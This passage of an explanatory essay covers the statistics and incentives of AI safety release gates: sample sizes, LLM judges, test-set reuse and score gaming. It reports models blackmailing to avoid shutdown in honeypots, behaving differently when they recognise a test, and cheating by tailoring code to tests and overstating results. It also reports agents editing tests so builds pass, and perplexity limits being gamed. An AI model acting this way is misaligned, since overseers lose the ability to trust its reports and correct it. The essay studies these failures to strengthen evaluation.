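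Testers who watch the results come in and stop when they look good can pass a system by chance, because a score that varies randomly will sometimes rise above the passing mark. *Anytime-valid* methods account for this with a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously, so testers can check the results as often as they like. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method to decide when a developer has looked long enough for new kinds of failure.

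Li and colleagues start from an idea that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 30/1,000, or 3%. To keep the estimate reliable when it is checked repeatedly, they imagine a gambler who bets each session that this chance has fallen below a chosen limit. As long as the chance is above the limit, the gambler should lose money on average. If the gambler wins a lot of money, that is strong evidence that the chance has fallen below the limit.

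Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 records of AI coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That limit may be good enough for a coding tool whose mistakes a programmer can undo, but it does little to rule out an unseen catastrophic failure.

*Always-valid* rules also help when an AI system keeps producing answers until one seems good enough to release. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), two simple stopping rules released wrong answers on 77% and 23% of the tasks the system could not solve. A rule that accounted for repeated tries released no wrong answers on those tasks, but it withheld an answer on 23% of the tasks the system could solve.

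### Clean records and rare harms

For severe harms, a developer wants to see no failures at all. A model with failure rate *q* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the rule of three:

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

A run of 100 trials without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A developer needs about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

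A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a looser standard in a similar example, where showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails and 77 if one does. The required number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, which gives 10,000 failures for 10 million requests. A company might accept 10,000 clumsy answers, but not 10,000 useful instructions for making a weapon. To expect less than one failure in those 10 million requests, it would need a rate below 1 in 10 million, which would take about 30 million trials without a failure to demonstrate.

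Kaur reviewed eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. They are big enough to detect common harms but often miss rare ones. If a model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, AdvBench's 520 prompts will almost certainly reveal it. If it fails on 1 in 1,000, AdvBench will produce no failures 59% of the time, and if it fails on 1 in 10,000, even the largest suite will produce none 81% of the time.

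More prompts are an expensive way to close this gap, and Kaur argues for better attackers. Suppose a skilled team can break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If one campaign fails, the evidence favours the acceptable model by

(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to 1.

Ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate equally well. But if a team of attackers also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model gives odds of only 1.5 to 1 that the model is acceptable, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a team's failures informative. The hundreds of prompts in one campaign also count as a single trial, because the attackers choose each prompt after seeing the last answer.

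These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a laboratory has to have the same attackers test a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the attackers' success rate. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attackers weren't skilled enough.

Developers can also test whether a model is capable of the harm in the first place. For a long task, such as setting up its own servers, they may divide the work into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what it means if the model fails every time. They show that the answer depends heavily on what happens after a failure in real use. If the model succeeds at each of *k* milestones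 with a small probability *p*, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts at individual milestones is roughly

*Bp*ᵏ if each failure sends it back to the start, and (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! if it keeps its progress.

If a model fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, provided that every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, that limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume, though the test cannot check this, that the model is no more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared position.

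These bounds apply only to situations like the tested ones. Kaur compared two popular attack suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attacks may look more like the test prompts than ordinary queries do, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The bounds also hold only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested.

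### When an AI model grades the answers

Thousands of trials produce more answers than people can read, so developers often use an AI judge. Its mistakes don't average out as the test grows. If *θ* is the true pass rate, *a* is the share of good answers that the judge accepts and *b* is the share of bad answers that it rejects, the expected score is

*aθ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *θ*).

Suppose the judge accepts every good answer but rejects only half of the bad ones. The unsafe build, with a true rate of 92%, then has an expected score of 96%, and its chance of reaching 95 passes in 100 rises from 18% to 79%. A judge can also be too harsh. If it rejects every bad answer but also 5% of the good ones, the sound build's expected score falls to about 92%, and the gate blocks that build about 81% of the time instead of 8%.

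A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing:

*θ* = (score + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

For the lenient judge, this gives (0.96 + 0.5 − 1)/0.5 = 0.92, which is correct. But the division also magnifies chance variation. On 100 cases, the standard error is 2.7 points with a perfect judge and 3.9 with the lenient judge after correction.

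The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also graded, which adds more uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 90% of the good answers and rejects 70% of the bad ones. Even with unlimited test answers, the developer needs about 200 human-graded ones to get an interval narrower than ten points, and the sound and unsafe builds are only five points apart.

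Lee and colleagues show that measuring the judge once and reusing the result for every new build can work if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case where they don't. The judge, Mistral Large, graded biology answers from two models. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, its grading scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler found that using the same correction for two models can even lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. A gate that compares a new build with the old one therefore needs new human grades whenever the style of the answers changes.

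A judge can still reduce the number of human checks needed. Li and colleagues combined a cheap judge with random checks and needed only 896 verified labels instead of 3,045, but they had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied the labels that their main experiment treated as correct, so the results support the statistical method more than AI grading.

### Why a test set wears out

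A held-out test gradually loses its value even if developers never see its questions, because the results they learn influence what they do next.

Suppose a team tries twenty changes to the unsafe build, and none improves its true pass rate of 92%. Each change only affects which cases the build fails. If each version's failures are independent of the others', there is about an 85% chance that the best of the twenty passes at least 96 of the 100 cases. The team then keeps that version and sincerely believes it has made progress.

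Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. A program then picked attributes that seemed to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them. Its predictions were correct for over 63% of the held-out set. The program followed a common procedure, but it used the same held-out data both to choose the attributes and to grade the result.

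Someone who sees only scores can deliberately inflate them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on prediction competitions in which a contestant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With *k* submissions and *n* test questions, the false improvement grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). A developer who keeps whatever changes raise the score does something similar unintentionally.

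### Making a test set last

The remedies limit how much each result reveals. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a tool that calculates how large a test set must be for a planned number of uses. To estimate one model's accuracy to within *ε*, with at most a probability *δ* of a larger error, it asks for

*n* = ln(1/*δ*)/(2*ε*²)

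labelled examples. If the team tests *H* versions and the developers never learn the results, the tool replaces *δ* with *δ*/*H*, because any of the *H* estimates could be wrong.

If the developers do learn each result, their next version can depend on everything they have learned so far. A series of *H* passes and fails has 2ᴴ possible histories, and each could lead the team to a different model. The tool makes the test accurate for all of them by using *δ*/2ᴴ, which gives

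*n* = (*H* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*ε*²).

The table shows the number of labels for *δ* = 1 in 10,000.

| Use of the test set | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,843 | 7,369 | 46,052 |
| 32 versions, results kept from developers | 2,536 | 10,141 | 63,381 |
| 32 versions, developers learn each pass or fail | 6,279 | 25,113 | 156,956 |
| 32 versions, a new test set for each | 81,152 | 324,512 | 2,028,192 |

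Reusing one large test set thus takes much less work than making 32 new ones. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds each. Safety cases can take far longer to label. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read what an AI agent did, 6,279 cases would take about 13 weeks of full-time work.

The count is also valid only if developers learn nothing beyond pass or fail. Engineers usually want to see the failed cases so they can fix the problem, but seeing those cases tells them much more about the test set and makes it unreliable sooner.

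Renggli and colleagues describe a scheme that needs fewer labels and suits a gate that builds rarely pass. The team replaces the test set as soon as a build passes, and the developers can then use the old one for practice. Until that pass, every result is a fail, so there are *H* possible histories instead of 2ᴴ, and 2,536 labels are enough for the five-point tolerance. If most builds pass, however, the scheme requires many test sets. Maiorano's gate passed 36 of 38 runs and would have used up 36 test sets.

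The formula is also conservative, because it has to work for any true pass rate. It requires about 3,700 cases for a single use to tell the 92% build from the 97% one with at most a 1% chance of error, while the exact calculation shows that 500 are enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) warns that bounds of this kind can lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed when a new version gives nearly the same answers as the old one. If at most 10% of the answers differ, people only need to label those, and about 2,200 labels per version are enough to compare the two to within one point.

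Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, limits the information differently. It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so the contestant learns nothing from small lucky gains. This also limits the number of announcements, because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by the margin only so many times. In the worst case, the error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, this bound increases by about 26%, whereas the false improvement from the majority-vote attack can grow tenfold.

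When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the official one, and they saw little sign that reusing the test data had inflated the scores. They suggest that people often use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their best result, and so follow the Ladder without knowing it. This protection weakens if one contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams sharing one company's test set could create the same problem.

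A release gate can't use the Ladder unchanged. It reports the best score so far, so a less safe build would receive its predecessor's good score. When the Ladder shows no improvement, the gate would have to treat that as no result and test the build on other cases before passing it.

Dwork and colleagues designed their method, Thresholdout, to check a score that developers already have. The developers measure a build on examples they can see, and the software compares the result with the score on hidden ones. If the two are close, it returns the visible score, so the developers learn only that the scores are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores.

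For *m* questions, an error of at most *τ* and a budget of *B* disagreements, the number of hidden examples grows roughly as

*B* × ln(*m*)/*τ*²,

or with about the square root of *B* when the budget is large. Questions are therefore cheap as long as the visible score is honest, and the developers mainly pay for the times when it has misled them. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

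The theorem is more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows than for choosing that number. For 100 questions, a five-point error, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 5.5 million examples. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, with looser settings than the proof requires, and the method still worked. A laboratory could do the same, but it would be relying on experiments like theirs rather than on the theorem's guarantee.

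### Choosing the pass mark

Even with a fresh test set and a perfect judge, someone has to decide whether a false pass or a false block is worse. Suppose one build in five has the unsafe 92% rate, the rest have the sound 97% rate, and a false block costs $1 million in delay. The last two columns show the expected cost of errors per build if a false pass costs $10 million or $100 million.

| Passes required in 100 | False pass | False block | Cost at $10 million | Cost at $100 million |
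|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 44.7% | 1.1% | $0.90 million | $8.95 million |
| 94 | 30.3% | 3.1% | $0.63 million | $6.09 million |
| 95 | 18.0% | 8.1% | $0.42 million | $3.66 million |
| 96 | 9.0% | 18.2% | $0.33 million | $1.95 million |
| 97 | 3.7% | 35.3% | $0.36 million | $1.02 million |
| 98 | 1.1% | 58.0% | $0.49 million | $0.69 million |

If a false pass costs $10 million, the best passing mark on the 100-case test is 96. If it costs $100 million, the best mark is 98, although the gate then blocks more than half of the sound builds. Raising the mark to 99 would leave the expected cost almost unchanged. A larger test reduces it much more. With 500 cases and a mark of 95%, the rates of false passes and false blocks are both below 1%, and the expected cost is at most about $0.2 million even if a false pass costs $100 million. If the extra 400 cases cost less than the roughly $0.5 million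 they save, the developer should buy them before debating the mark.

Kaur derives the standard of proof from the same trade. A release is worthwhile if

chance that the model is unsafe × cost of a false pass ≤ chance that it is safe × cost of a false block.

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is safe, needs test results that are at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model causes harm in 1 in 100 trials and a safe one does so half as often, this takes 915 trials with no harm. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 92,000. Few laboratories could meet this stricter standard for rare harms with ordinary prompts, though it is easy to write into a policy.

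The best mark also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a false pass does $100 million of damage but the company bears only a tenth of it, as in the release-day example. The company then uses the $10 million column and chooses 96, although 98 would be best for society as a whole. The total expected cost per build is $1.95 million at 96, compared with $0.69 million at 98.

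## Do developers fix the problem or the score?

A pass mark also affects what a team does after its build fails. The team can find and fix the cause of the model's dangerous answers, or it can train the model on cases much like the ones it failed. Both raise the score, and you can't tell from the score alone which the team chose.

### Effort follows the reward

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a larger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results has less reason to spend time on pupils' curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be better than a bonus for measurable work if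 the unmeasured work is important enough.

A safety team might have 40 hours a week to split between working to pass a known jailbreak test and looking for failures that nobody has tested for yet. If the launch depends only on the test, every hour spent looking for other failures delays the launch, and finding one delays it further. A company could therefore end up knowing less about its model under a strict gate than under a lenient one.

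The same score can also come from good work or from tricks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can get people to do the good work. In their model, someone has a limited budget of effort and puts an amount *x*ⱼ into each action *j*. The evaluator can't see the effort, only features such as test scores:

*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(Σⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ).

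Here *α*ⱼᵢ is how much a unit of action *j* contributes to feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator turns the features into a grade, and the person being graded chooses the efforts that maximize that grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework.

| One hour spent on | Adds to the test | Adds to the homework |
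|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If the test and the homework count equally and scores rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying raises both scores and adds ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 points to the grade. An hour of either trick raises only one score and adds ½ × 3 = 1.5 points. The student then does best by studying, even though a trick is the fastest way to raise each score separately. This holds as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

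Choosing the right weights works only if cheating and copying aren't too effective. Matching the points from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If each trick added 5 points an hour instead of 3, matching them would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. An evaluator can induce an action if and only if no mix of other actions produces features at least as good for less total effort. If any rule that rewards higher features can induce the action, a weighted sum of the features can too.

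A developer whose build fails the safety evaluation faces a similar choice. They can fix the cause, which is like studying, or train the model on cases like those in the test, which is like cheating. A separate audit plays the role of the homework. The audit can be useful even if the developer could game it too, because gaming both checks may take more effort than fixing the model.

Pass marks weaken this protection. If a gate requires 6 points on the test and 6 on the audit, with the same returns as in the table, a developer starting from zero needs 3 units of effort to fix the model and 4 to game both checks, so it fixes the model. But a developer that already has 6 on the audit and 3 on the test needs 1.5 units to fix the model and only 1 to game the test. The fix would also raise its audit score, but points above the pass mark earn nothing. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in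 Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to pass-or-fail rules like this, and to people who don't fully know the rule or how their actions affect the result.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort raises each score. Nobody has a full set of these numbers for AI safety, but Anthropic has published some of them.

### Training on the test

In a fictional scenario that Anthropic used in 2025, AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to stop such behaviour in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on three honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

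The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on those. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The model improved much more when trained on these examples, which gave reasons for behaving well.

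A third dataset was very different from the test. It consisted of ordinary chats in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Breaking a rule or evading oversight would help the user reach a reasonable goal, and they asked what to do. Claude wrote thoughtful answers in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Size in tokens (short pieces of text) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
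|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A gate that allowed 5% misbehaviour would pass all of the last three models. A broader automated audit showed differences between them, and the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour. Training on cases similar to those in the test had not reduced misalignment on audits the researchers kept out of training. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

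Anthropic had already seen something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had the honeypot training.

In this experiment, the real fix needed about one twenty-eighth as much data as training on cases like the test. That is encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before they found one that worked so well, and small details mattered. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. A team with a launch next week can generate more cases like the test, but it may not have time for that kind of research.

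Other ways of teaching principles also worked. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training also persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended principles they had been trained on beforehand. A developer therefore can't infer a model's values just from the good behaviour it was trained to show.

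These experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models from one company, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The problem also persists. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

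Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train on failed cases when the fault is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak, and the tested behaviour is the whole problem. Such training becomes misleading when the test is meant to stand for something broader. Anthropic cared about the blackmail result, for example, because it suggested how Claude might behave elsewhere, not because anyone expected customers to put Claude in that exact story.

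### Better scores without a better model

A developer can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies tested several private variants of a model on the site and published only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes against the other. Luck could therefore make one of two equal models look clearly better.

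This has the same effect as rerunning a failed test until it passes, except that the company submits a different variant each time. The Arena measures popularity, but a company could do the same with a safety test if it chooses which candidate's results reviewers see. Reviewers would need to see the scores of every candidate, including those the company rejected.

A form that the launch team fills in is even easier to game. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new product features. In most cases, a product team would complete a questionnaire and immediately receive a decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for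 new and complicated ones.

The planned review relied on the team's own answers both to identify the risks and to confirm that the team had dealt with them. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, gaming the review nearly always takes less effort than fixing the problem, because giving a reassuring answer takes almost none. Even an honest team could pass by mistake, since engineers who don't recognize a privacy risk won't mention it on the form, and an automated reviewer may have no other way to detect it. The same problem arises if those answers are also used to pick out the low-risk cases.

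### When the model recognizes the test

A score can mislead even if the developer did nothing to inflate it, because the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

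That figure measures how often the thought of being tested came up, not how often it changed what the model did. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring that effect. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly awareness of a test seems to have affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this awareness apparently affected a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount a good score.

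*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure a change in another new model, Claude Fable 5.2. The small experiment used a honeypot task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and chose the wording that seemed most likely to show an effect. Still, a gate that blocked any model with a cheating rate above 10% would have passed Fable 5.2 with the added line and blocked it without it.

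OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that a model's awareness of being tested can also make its score too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* examines how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, and compares their decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

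Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose changed the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. This may also explain part of peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was in a test and that the test measured its behaviour. If so, hiding a test's purpose may matter more than hiding that it is a test, although the two experiments used different tasks.

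OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats static evaluations, which are fixed sets of test cases, as a way to measure known risks. Their results may not carry over to real use, and models may recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and use, simulates deployment, and has auditors look for bad behaviour. These methods can find problems that nobody thought to test for, as happened with the long-running model that passed OpenAI's existing tests and then misbehaved when staff used it. However, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for.

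### AI agents that cheat

AI agents now write much of the code at the leading laboratories, so a developer can end up with a gamed score without anyone having decided to game it. An engineer may ask an agent to fix whatever made a build fail, and the agent may change the test or write code that handles only the tested cases, because that is quicker than fixing the problem.

Some models cheat more often than others. On a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall and almost never in most of the environments. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

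Some of the cheating was hard to spot. When peralice looked at some runs the grader had marked as cheating, Fable's descriptions of its work sounded so honest that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. The code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in Fable's descriptions were slightly different from the ones in its solutions, and the difference mattered.

Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had known flaws. It moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of the program and tailored its code to the test cases. peralice provisionally concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, much of the apparent improvement came from recognizing certain kinds of test.

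### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other measurements.

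Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n* and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity.

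Pachocki's reason for using this measure is that developers may not know which dangerous abilities to test for. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) says that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

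Under such a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite.

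A less extreme version would also work. If 1% of the tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million instead of one half, its average loss rises by

0.01 × ln(500,000) ≈ 0.13.

Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide. Auditors would notice a missing letter, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler tricks and cases where it is unclear what counts as a trick. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

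Even honest companies can get different numbers for the same ability, because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16 if the word is one token, but 4 if the word is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset.

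Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

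Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to game, because a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. This would cost the company almost nothing.

The remaining drawback is that a limit meant to give safety research more time could push companies toward a riskier way of making progress. If the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

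Pachocki had himself named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal, so Kaplan's objection is credible even though Kaplan works for a competitor that a naive limit might stop first. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several measures follows the logic of the classroom example, since a company would have to make its model look weaker on all of them at once, though it might still do so by testing the model poorly.

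Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems. They think a numerical limit is easier to enforce than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, and that others would probably notice serious gaming and improve the rule. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it. They would prefer a rule that also limits research on those methods.

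The proposal is still too vague to test. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a later OpenAI post, notes that the company has not specified the first limit or the evidence needed to go beyond it. Pachocki's post also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a developer has complied.

### Making the fix cheaper than the trick

Held-out tests protect against gaming only if they differ enough from the tests developers work on. If both sets are blackmail stories, training on one will raise the score on the other. Kutasov and colleagues could see the difference between their datasets because the broader audit covered other kinds of misbehaviour in other settings. A gate could pair its main test with an audit that measures the same underlying fault in an unfamiliar form, and require a build to do well on both.

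Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people generally don't regard secrecy as a robust solution, because information leaks through the decisions themselves and insiders gain an advantage. Developers therefore also need to rotate their tests. They can turn failures from real use into new test cases, and they should stop counting a case as evidence of safety once they train on it. Rotation makes scores harder to compare over time, since a lower score might mean only that the new test is more difficult. Running the old and new tests on the same build for one release would show how much of the change comes from the test.

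Developers can also measure how much a model's behaviour depends on the test. They can run the same task with and without a line stating its purpose, or compare test results with similar decisions in real use, as OpenAI has started to do. If one sentence changes a result from 34% to 7%, a cautious developer would use the 34% for the release gate.

Someone other than the launch team should choose the tests. Holmström and Milgrom recommend separating easily measured work from work that is hard to measure, so that a strong incentive for the first doesn't draw effort from the second. A company could make one team responsible for passing the gate and another for finding failures the gate misses, without tying the second team's rewards to the launch date. Outsiders can also check the tests, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI. For a limit on perplexity, Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the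 training code and data and then try to bring out abilities a company may have hidden.

A gate can also require developers to explain why a build failed before a new score counts. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, other parts of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that this gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary chats, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act. When they added tool descriptions to the chats in the training environments, without making the tools useful for anything, the model's behaviour on the honeypots improved faster.

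A team resubmitting a failed build could provide the same kind of evidence by naming the suspected cause, comparing models trained with and without the proposed fix, and reporting results on tests that weren't used to develop the fix. It could also disclose any training data that resembled the gate's tests, as Anthropic did when it named Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the only released models it had trained on such honeypots. A team in a hurry can invent a plausible cause, so reviewers should give the comparison more weight than the explanation.

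## How blocking checks weaken in software teams

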